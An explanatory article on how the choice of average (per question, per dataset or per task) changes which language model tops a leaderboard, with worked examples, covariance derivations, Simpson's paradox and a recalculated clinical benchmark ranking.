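# How the choice of average changes which language model ranks first

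## What does a leaderboard score average over?

A leaderboard ranks language models by an overall score, which is usually an average of their results on many tests. Several averages are in common use, and the choice among them can decide which model comes first. *EmbeddingGemma 2* (Schechter Vera, Dua and colleagues, 2026) compares a new Google model with its predecessor on a large multilingual benchmark. Both are embedding models, language models that turn a passage into a list of numbers so that software can find other passages with a similar meaning. The new model has the higher average if every test set counts equally, but the old one does if every type of task counts equally.

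### From questions to an overall score

A benchmark is a fixed test that researchers give to many models to compare them. Because one test covers a narrow range of work, they often combine many into a benchmark suite. The smallest unit in a suite is the question, which is one piece of work with a rule for marking the response. A question may be a multiple-choice item, a software bug to repair or a pile of files to sort. Questions that share a source and a marking rule make up a dataset, and a model's score on a dataset is usually the mean of its marks, such as the percentage it got right. Datasets that test the same kind of work, such as summarisation or coding, belong to one task. The overall score combines the results from the whole suite.

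*Rethinking Scale* (Wang and Brorsson, 2026), a study of small language models in finance, drew 50 questions from each of 20 public datasets. The datasets cover eight tasks, among them sentiment analysis, credit scoring and summarisation. Anyone who wants a single number per model has to decide whether to give equal weight to each of the 1,000 questions, each of the 20 datasets or each of the eight tasks.

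### Three averages and their weights

Suppose a suite has $D$ datasets grouped into $K$ tasks. Dataset $d$ has $n_d$ questions, and the suite has $N$ questions in total. Let $s_d$ be a model's mean score on dataset $d$, and let $m_d$ be the number of datasets in $d$'s task, including $d$.

The question-level average pools all the questions and takes one mean, so a dataset counts in proportion to its size:

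$$A_{\text{question}} = \sum_{d=1}^{D} \frac{n_d}{N}\, s_d$$

The dataset-level average is the plain mean of the dataset scores:

$$A_{\text{dataset}} = \sum_{d=1}^{D} \frac{1}{D}\, s_d$$

The task-level average takes two steps. It first averages the dataset scores within each task and then averages the task means with equal weight, which comes to

$$A_{\text{task}} = \sum_{d=1}^{D} \frac{1}{K\, m_d}\, s_d$$

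All three averages are therefore weighted sums of the same dataset scores, and they differ only in their weights, which add up to 1 in each case. If every dataset has the same number of questions, as with Wang and Brorsson's samples of 50, the first two averages agree. If every task has the same number of datasets, the last two agree. The finance study's 20 datasets cannot divide evenly among its eight tasks, so a dataset-level average would give some tasks more weight than others.

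Researchers sometimes use two of these rules in the same paper. *AutoGUIWorld* (2026), which covers agents that operate a computer through its screen, weights four interactive benchmarks equally in its overall score, whatever their size. For a fifth benchmark, ScreenSpot-Pro, it pools all 1,581 examples instead of averaging the benchmark's subgroup percentages.

The English version of MTEB, the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark, shows how much the weights can change. An appendix to *Conceptizer* (2026) counts MTEB's English datasets by task, omitting one reranking dataset that did not fit in memory. Including that dataset brings the total to 41. The table lists both sets of weights alongside the task means that Schechter Vera and colleagues report for EmbeddingGemma 2.

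| Task | Datasets | Weight in the dataset-level average | Weight in the task-level average | EmbeddingGemma 2's mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval (finding relevant documents) | 10 | 24.4% | 14.3% | 51.7 |
| Semantic similarity (how close two sentences are in meaning) | 9 | 22.0% | 14.3% | 83.2 |
| Classification | 8 | 19.5% | 14.3% | 88.8 |
| Clustering | 8 | 19.5% | 14.3% | 55.4 |
| Pair classification (for example, whether two questions are duplicates) | 3 | 7.3% | 14.3% | 86.4 |
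| Reranking (reordering search results) | 2 | 4.9% | 14.3% | 46.3 |
| Summarisation (scoring supplied summaries) | 1 | 2.4% | 14.3% | 35.1 |

The model scores 68.5 on the dataset-level average and 63.9 on the task-level average. Its two weakest tasks, reranking and summarisation, together account for about 7% of the weight in the dataset-level average and 29% in the task-level average. This difference in weighting produces a gap of more than four points from the same results, so a model's score under one average can't be compared with a rival's score under the other.

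The weighted-sum formula for the question-level average requires each question to belong to exactly one group, which is not always the case in real suites. *EvoWeave* (2026) checks this on several agent benchmarks. On ScienceWorld, weighting the category scores by their question counts reproduces the overall mean to numerical precision. On another benchmark, 48 questions span more than one site and so belong to no single category. Every configuration does worse on those questions, and the weighted category scores come out 1.23 to 1.69 points above the true overall mean.

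The dataset score must also be a mean over questions. Some common measures are not, such as F1, which combines the share of a model's alarms that are correct with the share of real cases it catches. *Gate AI* (2026), an evaluation of security tools for language models, pools the counts of correct and incorrect alarms from all datasets and computes one F1. This pooled F1 is a weighted average of the dataset F1 scores, but the weights depend on how many alarms the model raised and how many real cases it missed, so they differ between models. Its alternative, a plain mean over datasets, skips any dataset where F1 is undefined because every item has the same correct label. The two averages therefore differ in the datasets they cover as well as in their weights.

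### Why some suites average within tasks first

*InfoOrgBench* (Ou, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tests how well AI agents sort scattered records into folders, and it uses the two-step rule. It has three families of 50 questions each, built from meeting summaries, issue-tracker threads and software design proposals. Scores are averaged within each family, and the overall score is the plain mean of those three averages. The best system, the model GPT-6.1 Sol running in the DeepSeek Harness agent software, scored 77.8, 76.6 and 95.2 on the families, and 83.2 overall.

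With 50 questions in every family, pooling all 150 would give the same 83.2, so for now the rule has no effect on the ranking. It would matter if the suite grew unevenly. If the suite had 150 design questions instead of 50 and the system did equally well on them, the pooled score would rise to 88.0, while the family average would stay at 83.2. Design proposals are the easiest family for every system tested, and a maintainer could add more of them from a public repository with little effort.

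Ou and colleagues apply similar reasoning within each question. They score a folder tree by taking records three at a time and checking whether the right two sit closer together. More of these triples test the upper layer of folders than the lower, so the main score averages the two layers' scores to keep the upper layer from dominating. They also report a pooled score.

The usual reason for averaging within tasks is to keep those with more benchmarks from dominating the result. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (Alrashed and Orabona, 2025), which compares sources of training text for Arabic, Turkish and Hindi models, averages within each evaluation category and then across categories for this reason. *On the Robustness of Multilingual Text Embedding Rankings* (Gjorgjevikj, Koroušić Seljak and Eftimov, 2026) raises the same concern about plain averages over embedding datasets, which can tilt a ranking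 towards the tasks or languages with the most datasets.

The imbalance can be large. *GENEB* (2026), a benchmark for models of DNA sequences, has 100 datasets in 13 categories. Two of the categories, histone modifications and promoters, contain 52 of the datasets. Together they would have 52% of the weight in a dataset-level average, but they have two thirteenths, or about 15%, in the task-level average that the paper uses as its main score.

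The number of datasets in a task often reflects how easy they were to collect, which is a poor reason to give the task more weight. But in English MTEB, the two-step rule raises the single summarisation dataset from 2.4% of the score to 14.3%, so any peculiarity of that dataset counts almost six times as much. The rule also makes the result depend on how the tasks are divided. Splitting retrieval into two tasks would nearly double its share of the score without adding any questions.

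"Equal weight" is an incomplete description unless it includes the unit being weighted. *Dual Exam* (2026) has a track for world models, systems that predict what a scene will look like after an action. Its overall score is the plain mean of eight scenarios with 50 cases each, so every case has the same weight, as does every scenario. The broader domains have different weights because they contain different numbers of scenarios. The physical domain has three and makes up 37.5% of the score, while the social domain has one and makes up 12.5%.

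### The trouble with the word "task"

Leaderboards use the same terms for different averages. MTEB is the most confusing case because its vocabulary changed. In 2022, "task" meant a kind of work. The launch announcement, Hugging Face's *MTEB* (2022), counted 56 datasets across 8 tasks, and the original paper, *MTEB* (2022), described 8 tasks with up to 15 datasets each. By the time of the multilingual expansion, *MMTEB* (2025), "task" meant a single dataset, and a kind of work was called a "task category".

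The leaderboard's column headings follow the newer usage. "Mean (Task)" is the dataset-level average, which gives each dataset equal weight. "Mean (TaskType)", which Schechter Vera and colleagues shorten to "Mean(Type)", is the task-level average, and this is the one that gives each kind of work equal weight. One summary chart for EmbeddingGemma 2 plots Mean (Task) for three benchmark suites and Mean (Type) for a fourth, with the difference explained in a footnote.

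Elsewhere, "task" often means one question. For example, Ou and colleagues describe their suite as 150 tasks. In *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026), a "task-level mean" is the average over repeated runs of one problem, which is a level below any of the averages discussed here.

The older terms "micro" and "macro" are ambiguous too. Micro usually means that the smaller units count equally and macro that the larger ones do, but authors differ on which units these are. *Gate AI* calls the plain mean over datasets the macro average, while *GENEB* calls it the micro average.

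| Term | Where it appears | Name used here |
|---|---|---|
| Mean (Task) | MTEB leaderboard | Dataset-level average |
| Mean (TaskType) or Mean (Type) | MTEB leaderboard; Schechter Vera and colleagues | Task-level average |
| Micro average | *Gate AI* | Question-level average |
| Micro average | *GENEB* | Dataset-level average |
| Macro average | *Gate AI* | Dataset-level average |
| Macro average | *GENEB*; Alrashed and Orabona | Task-level average |
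| Task-level mean | *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* | Mean over repeated runs of one question |

From here on, "dataset" means one test set with its own questions and score, and "task" means a kind of work that one or more datasets test. Gjorgjevikj and colleagues use the same convention in their study of MTEB, for the same reason.

### What the score is an estimate of

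A leaderboard score estimates a model's expected success on some mix of work, which statisticians call the estimand. The weights in the average describe the mix. The question-level average is the model's expected mark on a question drawn at random from the whole suite, with every question equally likely. The dataset-level average is its expected mark if a dataset is drawn first, then a question within it. For the task-level average, the draw starts with a task, then a dataset within that task, then a question. A model can have the highest expected mark under one of these averages and not under another.

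In the opening case, Schechter Vera and colleagues write that EmbeddingGemma 2 improves on its predecessor on multilingual text. It does if every dataset in the suite counts equally, scoring 61.36 to the predecessor's 61.15. If every kind of work counts equally, the predecessor leads by 54.31 to 53.82. Both averages are valid, but "better on multilingual text" doesn't specify which one is meant.

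What a score averages over depends on where the benchmark's questions come from. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026), a study of chance in leaderboard rankings, bases its statistical theory on the assumption that questions are independent draws from one distribution, but it also points out that many benchmarks have a fixed mix of sources instead. SWE-bench, which tests whether models can fix real software, takes its problems from a set of code repositories, and a new version would probably keep roughly the same proportion from each. A SWE-bench score therefore estimates a model's success rate on that mix, which may not resemble the software a particular user maintains.

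The order of the calculation also affects the score. InfoOrgBench multiplies two parts for each question, one for correct grouping and one for avoiding needless folders, and then averages the products. Ou and colleagues note that averaging each part separately and then multiplying the averages would estimate a different quantity. Suppose a system earns 1.0 and 0.8 for the two parts on one question, and 0 and 1.0 on another. Multiplying first gives 0.40, while averaging first gives 0.45.

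The weights in an average affect developers before any leaderboard appears. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) averages scores within categories such as instruction-following and safety, then across them. The model's developers used the result to compare versions and tried to raise it during development. A one-point gain in a category's average counts the same whether the category has two evaluations or ten, so a team short of time has reason to look for the points that are easiest to gain.

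Often nobody chose the mix of items that a score averages over. The agent track of *Dual Exam* uses a question-level average over 1,088 items, of which 524 involve physical tasks and 109 scientific ones. Physical work therefore makes up 48% of the score and scientific work 10%. The paper states that these weights reflect the number of items available, not the importance of the domains. When it gives the four domains equal weight instead, GPT 6 Astra stays in first place, but DeepSeek V4.1 Flash rises from sixth to second.

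## How can the same results put different models first?

Two averages of the same results can put different models first because the averages weight the datasets differently and models do well on different datasets. If three models have different enough strengths, each can come first under one of the three averages.

### One set of results with three leaders

Suppose a suite has four datasets. Task 1 has three of them, with 1,000, 100 and 100 questions, and task 2 has one, with 200. Three models get these scores, in percent:

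| Dataset | Questions | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1, large dataset | 1,000 | 90 | 70 | 65 |
| Task 1, small dataset | 100 | 60 | 85 | 65 |
| Task 1, small dataset | 100 | 60 | 85 | 65 |
| Task 2, only dataset | 200 | 60 | 55 | 80 |

For the question-level average, multiply each score by the dataset's number of questions, add up the products and divide by the 1,400 questions in the suite:

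$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{A:}\quad & (90{,}000 + 6{,}000 + 6{,}000 + 12{,}000)/1{,}400 = 81.4 \\
\text{B:}\quad & (70{,}000 + 8{,}500 + 8{,}500 + 11{,}000)/1{,}400 = 70.0 \\
\text{C:}\quad & (65{,}000 + 6{,}500 + 6{,}500 + 16{,}000)/1{,}400 = 67.1
\end{aligned}
$$

The dataset-level average is the plain mean of the four scores:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{A:}\quad & (90 + 60 + 60 + 60)/4 = 67.5 \\
\text{B:}\quad & (70 + 85 + 85 + 55)/4 = 73.75 \\
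\text{C:}\quad & (65 + 65 + 65 + 80)/4 = 68.75
\end{aligned}
$$

For the task-level average, take the mean of the three scores in task 1, then average it with the score in task 2:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{A:}\quad & (90 + 60 + 60)/3 = 70, \quad (70 + 60)/2 = 65 \\
\text{B:}\quad & (70 + 85 + 85)/3 = 80, \quad (80 + 55)/2 = 67.5 \\
\text{C:}\quad & (65 + 65 + 65)/3 = 65, \quad (65 + 80)/2 = 72.5
\end{aligned}
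$$

A wins at question level, B at dataset level and C at task level. A's lead of 11.4 points at question level turns into last place under both of the other averages. The weights explain why:

| Model | Datasets it leads on | Their weight at question level | At dataset level | At task level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The large dataset in task 1 | 71.4% | 25% | 16.7% |
| B | The two small datasets in task 1 | 14.3% | 50% | 33.3% |
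| C | The only dataset in task 2 | 14.3% | 25% | 50% |

### Why the gap between two models changes

A ranking depends only on the gaps between models, so we can compare two models at a time. Suppose a suite has $K$ tasks. Let $m_k$ be the number of datasets in task $k$, and let the gap $g_k$ be the first model's mean score on those datasets minus the second model's. A bar over a letter denotes the unweighted mean across tasks.

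The task-level gap counts every task once:

$$G_{\text{task}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} g_k = \bar{g}$$

The dataset-level gap counts each task once for every dataset it contains:

$$G_{\text{dataset}} = \frac{\sum_k m_k\, g_k}{\sum_k m_k} = \frac{\frac{1}{K}\sum_k m_k\, g_k}{\bar{m}}$$

Subtracting one from the other gives

$$G_{\text{dataset}} - G_{\text{task}} = \frac{\frac{1}{K}\sum_k m_k\, g_k - \bar{m}\,\bar{g}}{\bar{m}} = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(m, g)}{\bar{m}}$$

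The numerator is the covariance of $m$ and $g$, which measures whether they rise and fall together. If the first model's gap tends to be larger in tasks with more datasets, the covariance is positive and the model does better at dataset level than at task level. If the gap tends to be larger in tasks with fewer datasets, the covariance is negative and the model does better at task level.

We can check the formula with two tasks. The first model leads by 4 points on a task with four datasets and trails by 10 on a task with one. The dataset-level gap is $(4 \times 4 - 10)/5 = +1.2$, and the task-level gap is $(4 - 10)/2 = -3$, so the first model wins under the dataset average and loses under the task average. The two gaps differ by 4.2 points. The mean number of datasets per task is 2.5, and the mean gap is −3. The larger task is 1.5 datasets and 7 points above these means, and the smaller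 task is the same distance below them. For each task, the product of the two deviations is 10.5, so the covariance is 10.5, and dividing it by the mean of 2.5 datasets gives 4.2.

The formula also lets us compare two models without their task scores. On the multilingual benchmark, EmbeddingGemma 2 leads its predecessor by 0.21 points in the dataset-level average but trails by 0.49 in the task-level average. Its margin is 0.70 points higher at dataset level than at task level, so it must, on the whole, compare better with its predecessor in tasks with more datasets.

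The same relation holds between the question-level and dataset-level averages if $m$ is the number of questions in each dataset and $g$ is the gap on each dataset. In the three-model example, A leads B by 11.4 points in the question-level average but trails by 6.25 in the dataset-level average, because A's big win is on the dataset with 1,000 questions.

Evolutionary biologists know this relation as part of the Price equation. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, derives it for a population whose types differ in fitness, meaning the number of descendants they leave. Selection changes the population's average value of a trait by the covariance between fitness and the trait, divided by mean fitness. Here the types are tasks, fitness is the number of datasets, and the trait is the gap. The full equation has another term for traits that change between generations, but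 it is zero here because changing the weights doesn't change the scores.

Frank calls the equation a mathematical tautology, meaning that it rewrites one quantity in another form. It is therefore exact even for two tasks and needs no statistical assumptions, as long as the covariance divides by $K$ rather than $K - 1$. It cannot explain why a model does better in tasks with many datasets.

Frank also writes the covariance as a slope times a variance, which separates the suite's contribution from the models':

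$$G_{\text{dataset}} - G_{\text{task}} = \beta \times \frac{\operatorname{Var}(m)}{\bar{m}}$$

Here $\beta$ is the slope of the best-fit line for the gaps plotted against the number of datasets, and it depends on the two models. The other factor measures how unevenly the suite divides its datasets among tasks, and a maintainer can calculate it before testing any model. English MTEB has seven tasks with 10, 9, 8, 8, 3, 2 and 1 datasets, which gives a factor of about 2.0. If one model's gap over another grows by half a point for each extra dataset in a task, its dataset-level gap will be about one point higher than its task-level gap.

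### Lessons from trials in schools and clinics

Researchers face the same choice of average in trials that assign whole schools or clinics to a treatment. *Inference for Cluster Randomized Experiments with Non-ignorable Cluster Sizes* (Bugni, Shaikh and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical state where half the schools have 40 students each and half have 10. A treatment raises every student's outcome by 1 in the big schools and lowers it by 2 in the small ones. The average effect is −0.5 if every school counts equally and +0.4 if every student does. A policymaker could reasonably reject the treatment based on the first figure or adopt it based on the second.

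The two averages agree if all the schools are the same size, if the treatment has the same effect everywhere, or if the effect varies for reasons unrelated to size. On a leaderboard, they agree if every task has the same number of datasets, if the gap between the models is the same in every task, or if the gap is uncorrelated with the number of datasets.

A difference in difficulty between large and small tasks is not enough to change the order. EmbeddingGemma 2 scores 4.6 points higher on English MTEB at dataset level than at task level because it tends to score higher on the tasks with more datasets. If a rival's scores follow the same pattern, its average rises by the same amount and the gap between the two models stays the same. *Demystifying estimands in cluster-randomised trials* (2023) makes the same point about medical trials. When researchers measure an effect as a difference in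 means, the two averages differ only if the effect varies with cluster size, regardless of whether patients in large clinics are healthier to begin with.

Sampling can change the weights without anyone intending it. Suppose that in Bugni and colleagues' example, the researchers test 10 students from each big school and 5 from each small one. The mean effect per sampled student is then 0, which matches neither the average over schools nor the average over students. With other sample sizes, this mean could fall anywhere between −1.72 and 0.93.

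Benchmark designers often test models on a sample of each dataset. The source datasets for Wang and Brorsson's finance suite range from 139 examples of Australian credit decisions to about 20,500 news headlines. If every example counted equally, the headlines would have almost 150 times the weight of the credit decisions. The study removes that difference by using the same sample size for every dataset. Researchers who do this to save money are also choosing to weight the datasets equally.

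### The weight at which the order flips

With two tasks, the choice of average comes down to one number, the weight $w$ on the first task. In the example with gaps of +4 and −10, the overall gap is

$$4w - 10(1 - w) = 14w - 10$$

The gap between the two models' averages is zero when the task the first model wins has a weight of $w = 10/14$, or about 71%. The first model leads if the weight is higher than that. It therefore leads under the dataset-level average, which gives this task a weight of 80%, but trails under the task-level average, which gives it 50%. In general, if a model leads by $a$ points on one task and trails by $b$ on the other, the order flips when the task it wins has a weight of $b/(a+b)$.

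A maintainer can push a task past the flip weight just by adding datasets. If the first task had two datasets, it would have 67% of the weight in the dataset-level average, and the first model would lose. Adding a third dataset with the same 4-point gap would raise the task's weight to 75%, and the first model would win. In the task-level average, the first model would trail by 3 points in both cases.

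A compromise between the two averages is possible, but it still has to rank one model above the other. *Saturation in G* (2026), a paper on clinical trials, describes a family of weighted averages that includes the average over individuals, which weights clusters in proportion to their size, and the average over clusters, which weights them equally. A leaderboard could weight each task by the square root of its number of datasets. The task with four datasets would then have twice the weight of the task with one, or 67% of the total, and the first model would trail by 0.67 points.

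With more than two tasks, there is no single flip weight. But if the weights move in a straight line from one set to another, the gap between two models changes at a constant rate, so their overall scores under both sets are enough to find the crossing point. *StoreBench* (2026), which tests agents that run an online store, provides a real example. Its overall score weights business results at 70%, reliability at 20% and continuity at 10%. As a check, the paper recalculates the ranking with business at 50% and reliability at 40%.

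| Weights | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business 70%, reliability 20% | 0.700 | 0.668 | 0.552 | 0.538 |
| Business 50%, reliability 40% | 0.748 | 0.720 | 0.608 | 0.619 |

Gemini 3.8 Flash leads GPT-5.6 Sol by 0.014 with the original weights and trails by 0.011 with the alternative ones. They would tie a little more than halfway from the original weights to the alternative ones, with about 59% of the weight on business and 31% on reliability. DeepSeek-V4-Pro stays first with both sets of weights, though its lead over Claude Opus 4.8 shrinks from 0.032 to 0.028. The components here are aspects of one job, but the arithmetic is the same for separate tasks.

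### What a reversal requires

Two models can swap ranks only if each does better than the other on some tasks. This is common among real models. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) sorts questions from many benchmarks by subject, and 29.5% of its model pairs have one order on science and the opposite order on art and sports. Some pairs have similar overall accuracy but quite different scores by category, so a small change in the category weights can reverse their order.

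The weights must also move towards the work on which the trailing model is stronger, and by enough to cover the leader's margin. If the weight of task $k$ changes from $w_k$ to $w'_k$, the overall gap changes by

$$\sum_{k} (w'_k - w_k)\, g_k$$

This gives a quick way to rule out a reversal. Let $T$ be the share of the total weight that moves between tasks. The gap between two models' averages cannot change by more than $T$ times the difference between the largest and smallest task gaps. Switching English MTEB from the dataset-level to the task-level average moves about 28% of the weight. If one model's gaps over another range from −5 to +5 across the tasks, a lead above 2.8 points cannot disappear. A smaller lead may also survive, because the change reaches this limit only if all the moved weight goes from the task where the leader is furthest ahead to the one where it is furthest behind.

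In *FinTrace* (2026), a test of how well models use software tools for financial work, changing the weights has almost no effect on the ranking. The overall score is the plain mean of nine metrics. A language model judges six of them, which together have 67% of the weight, and algorithms calculate the other three. Giving the two groups equal weight shifts about 17% of the total weight to the algorithmic metrics, and only the eighth and ninth of the 13 models swap places.

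Moving more weight between categories does not necessarily change the order much. In *GENEB*, switching from the dataset-level to the task-level average takes more than a third of the total weight away from the two biggest categories. Yet the two rankings of its 40 models have a correlation of 0.988, where 1 would mean an identical order. The scores change by only 0.009 on average, out of a maximum of 1. A suite's categories can differ greatly in size with little effect on the ranking if the gaps between models have little to do with the number of datasets in each category.

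A small change in the benchmarks' weights can be enough to change which model ranks first, though the size of the change needed varies between leaderboards. When *BenchScope* (2026) drew random weights for six benchmarks, the leader changed in 38% of trials.

A model that leads another on every dataset also leads under the question-level, dataset-level and task-level averages, and under any other positive weights that are the same for both models. Each average multiplies the gaps between the two models' dataset scores by positive weights and adds them up, so if every gap is positive, the total is too. If the model trails on even one dataset, some set of weights puts it behind, although perhaps not one that anyone would use in practice.

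A model can lead on every task and still lose at question level. In the three-model example, suppose B had scored 65 instead of 55 on task 2. B would then lead A on both task means, 80 to 70 and 65 to 60, and would win at both dataset level and task level. But A would still lead 81.4 to 71.4 at question level, because most of the questions are in one task 1 dataset, where B trails A by 20 points. To be sure of the order under all three averages, one has to compare the models on each dataset.

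### Simpson's paradox

In Simpson's paradox, one model is ahead in every group of datasets but behind overall. This can happen to a mean score when the models ran on different datasets, because each model's average then has its own weights, but not when both models have complete results and the same weights. People sometimes use the term for any change of order between averages, which is a different problem.

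Suppose model A scores 90 on easy datasets and 50 on hard ones, and model B scores 85 and 45. A has results for one easy dataset and three hard ones, so its mean is $(90 + 3 \times 50)/4 = 60$. B has results for three easy datasets and one hard one, so its mean is $(3 \times 85 + 45)/4 = 75$. B's mean is 15 points higher, but A would lead by 5 if both models were averaged over the same datasets, whatever the mix of easy and hard.

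This error can also be calculated from a covariance. *Sampling techniques for big data analysis in finite population inference* (2018) gives the formula for surveys that reach only part of a population. The sample mean differs from the true mean by the covariance between being in the sample and the quantity measured, divided by the share of the population in the sample. Suppose the full suite has four easy datasets and four hard ones, and each model ran on four of the eight. With complete results, A would average 70 and B 65. A ran disproportionately on datasets where it scores low, and its covariance is −5. Dividing by one half gives −10, which lowers A's score from 70 to 60. B's covariance is +5, which raises its score from 65 to 75.

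The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) explains that such a reversal cannot occur if both models ran on easy and hard datasets in the same proportions. *The Amalgamation and Geometry of Two-by-Two Contingency Tables* (Good and Mittal, 1987) shows that suitable sampling designs also prevent a broader version of the paradox, in which the overall difference falls outside the range of the differences within groups. A reversal also requires the models' ranges of scores to overlap. If A's score on hard datasets were higher than B's score on easy ones, no mix of datasets could put B ahead.

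In *Beyond Simpson's Paradox*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests, or proposed changes to software projects, written by AI coding agents. They compared how often projects merged, or accepted, pull requests with a named co-author, usually a human, and those without one.

| Agent | Share of all pull requests | Share with a co-author | Merged, with co-author | Merged, without |
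|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 64.9% | 1.2% | 78.3% | 82.6% |
| Copilot | 14.8% | 89.4% | 47.4% | 6.2% |
| Devin | 14.4% | 95.9% | 55.1% | 21.6% |
| Cursor | 4.6% | 69.8% | 66.3% | 62.7% |
| Claude Code | 1.4% | 76.7% | 60.2% | 55.1% |
| All five | 100% | 32.0% | 53.8% | 79.8% |

Overall, pull requests with a co-author have a merge rate 26 points lower than those without, but for four of the five agents their merge rate is higher. Codex causes this reversal because it has a high merge rate and rarely lists a co-author. It supplies about 94% of the pull requests without a co-author and about 2% of those with one, so the two overall rates come from almost entirely different agents. If both rates weight each agent by its share of all pull requests, the rate for those with a co-author is about 8 points higher.

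A fair comparison also depends on the choice of groups, so that 8-point advantage does not show that human help works. When Yu and colleagues compared pull requests within the same software project, Devin's gap fell from 33.5 points to 1.6. Copilot's fell from 41.2 to 4.8 once they also excluded pull requests with a single saved change, many of which were unfinished drafts. Neither remaining gap is statistically distinguishable from zero, although the Copilot comparison had only 38 pull requests without a co-author and could have missed a moderate effect.

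The same problem can affect comparisons between the agents themselves. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (Pinna, Gong and colleagues, 2026) studied 7,156 pull requests from the same collection. Projects accepted 82% of documentation changes but only 66% of new features. Claude Code had the highest acceptance rate on both kinds of work, yet it came third overall, with 71.9% to Codex's 77.9%, because more than half of its pull requests were for new features. This is only a partial case of the paradox, since Claude Code did worse than other agents on some work, such as writing tests. Its sample was also small, at 139 pull requests.

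Leaderboards are open to Simpson's paradox whenever their entries cover different questions. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) notes that standard agent leaderboards rank systems by mean accuracy even when the sets of questions differ. Developers can also benefit from leaving results out. In an example from *Efficient Benchmarking of Language Models* (2023), one model has win rates (the share of rival models it beats) of 0.9, 0.9 and 0 on three tests, and a second has 0.8 on all three. The second model has the higher average, 0.8 to 0.6. But if the first model's developer never submits the third result and the leaderboard skips missing scores, the first model leads by 0.9 to 0.8. Maintainers can restrict the comparison to shared datasets or estimate the missing scores, though estimating them requires additional assumptions.

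Simpson's paradox, in which one model leads in every group of questions but trails overall, can occur even when every model has answered every question, if the score is not a mean over questions. *Simpson's Bias in NLP Training* (2021) uses the term "Simpson's bias" for the difference between averaging a metric over groups and calculating it once on the pooled data. Pooled F1 can produce the paradox because it weights each group partly by how many items the model labels positive, so the weights can differ between models.

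One security tool can have a higher F1 than another on every dataset but a lower F1 when the datasets are pooled. For example, two tools might be tested on two datasets with 100 real attacks each. On the easy dataset, both tools raise 100 alarms, of which 90 are correct for the first tool and 89 for the second, so their F1 scores are 0.90 and 0.89. On the hard dataset, the first tool raises 300 alarms and catches all 100 attacks, while the second raises 30 alarms, all of them correct, so their F1 scores are 0.50 and 0.46. But the pooled F1 is 0.63 for the first tool and 0.72 for the second. The first tool falls behind because its 200 false alarms on the hard dataset give that dataset two thirds of the weight in its pooled score, compared with 39% for the second tool.

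## How often does the leader change among real models?

When real models are ranked by a different average, the leader usually stays the same and most of the changes are below first place. On a clinical benchmark where the leader does change, the top two models have almost equal scores. The evidence covers medicine, finance, data analysis and multilingual search. These cases are not a random sample of leaderboards, so they cannot establish how often the leader changes in general, but they do show what makes a change likely.

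### A clinical benchmark where first place becomes a tie

In *Counterfactual Evaluation Reveals Hidden Capability Profiles in Clinical LLMs and Agents*, Turk (2026) tested whether six frontier models change their advice when a patient's records change. The questions come from 224 cancer cases of the kind that specialists meet to discuss before agreeing on treatment. Each model recommends treatment twice, first from the original records and then after a program has altered a fact in them. For example, if the program changes a tumour from positive to negative for HER2, a protein that some drugs target, the model should stop recommending those drugs. Another language model gives 1 point if the recommendations changed in the direction Turk had specified in advance, half a point if the response acknowledged the altered fact but kept the same recommendations, and 0 otherwise.

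The alterations fall into five families of very different sizes. Turk's overall score pools all 789 questions, so it is a question-level average. Each family is one dataset that tests one task, so weighting the families equally gives an average that is both dataset-level and task-level. Turk doesn't publish that average, but the family scores are enough to calculate it.

| Change to the records | Questions | Weight when pooled | Weight if families are equal | Grok 4.20 | GPT-5 | GPT-5's gap |
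|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgery added or removed | 306 | 38.8% | 20% | 0.172 | 0.082 | −0.090 |
| Failed earlier treatment added | 269 | 34.1% | 20% | 0.868 | 0.779 | −0.089 |
| Biomarker result reversed | 129 | 16.3% | 20% | 0.496 | 0.504 | +0.008 |
| Biomarker result deleted | 80 | 10.1% | 20% | 0.225 | 0.406 | +0.181 |
| Cancer stage changed | 5 | 0.6% | 20% | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0 |

Grok 4.20 leads GPT-5 by 0.046 in the pooled average. It is about 0.09 ahead in each of the two largest families, which together have 73% of the weight. Weighting the families equally cuts that share to 40% and doubles the weight of the family with deleted biomarkers, where GPT-5 scores best of the six models and Grok scores worst. GPT-5 then leads, 0.554 to 0.552.

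| Model | Pooled (published) | Five families equal (calculated) | Four families equal, without cancer stage (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 0.473 | 0.552 | 0.440 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.439 | 0.521 | 0.427 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.432 | 0.506 | 0.432 |
| GPT-5 | 0.427 | 0.554 | 0.443 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.394 | 0.487 | 0.383 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.309 | 0.328 | 0.335 |

With all five families, switching from pooled to equal weights moves GPT-5 from fourth place to first, while the other five models keep their order. GPT-5 only narrowly takes the lead. If the weights move in a straight line from the pooled set to the equal set, it ties the former leader about 96% of the way along.

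A difference of 0.002 is best read as a tie. Turk gives no confidence intervals for the scores, but a rough standard error for this difference is 0.02, ten times GPT-5's lead. That estimate treats the answers as independent and assumes the widest spread of marks that each family's mean allows. The cancer-stage family contributes nothing to it because both models got full marks on all five questions. If GPT-5 had lost half a point on one of those five, its overall score would have dropped by 0.02 and Grok would have stayed first. By the same method, Grok's lead in the pooled average is a little over two standard errors.

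Changing the judge also shifted the gap between GPT-5 and Grok by more than GPT-5's lead in the equal-weight average. In the main results, GPT-5.4 judged every model except itself. When Turk had Claude Opus 4.7 judge all six, GPT-5's pooled score fell by more than Grok's, and Grok's lead widened from 0.046 to 0.069. The paper gives no family scores from that judge, but a similar shift in the equal-weight average would put Grok back in front.

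There is no strong reason to prefer either set of weights. The family sizes depend partly on how often a text-matching program found something to alter. It made no change in 73 of the 153 eligible questions on deleted biomarkers, and Turk dropped those 73 from the scoring. If all 153 had counted and the family scores had stayed the same, Grok's pooled lead over GPT-5 would have been 0.026.

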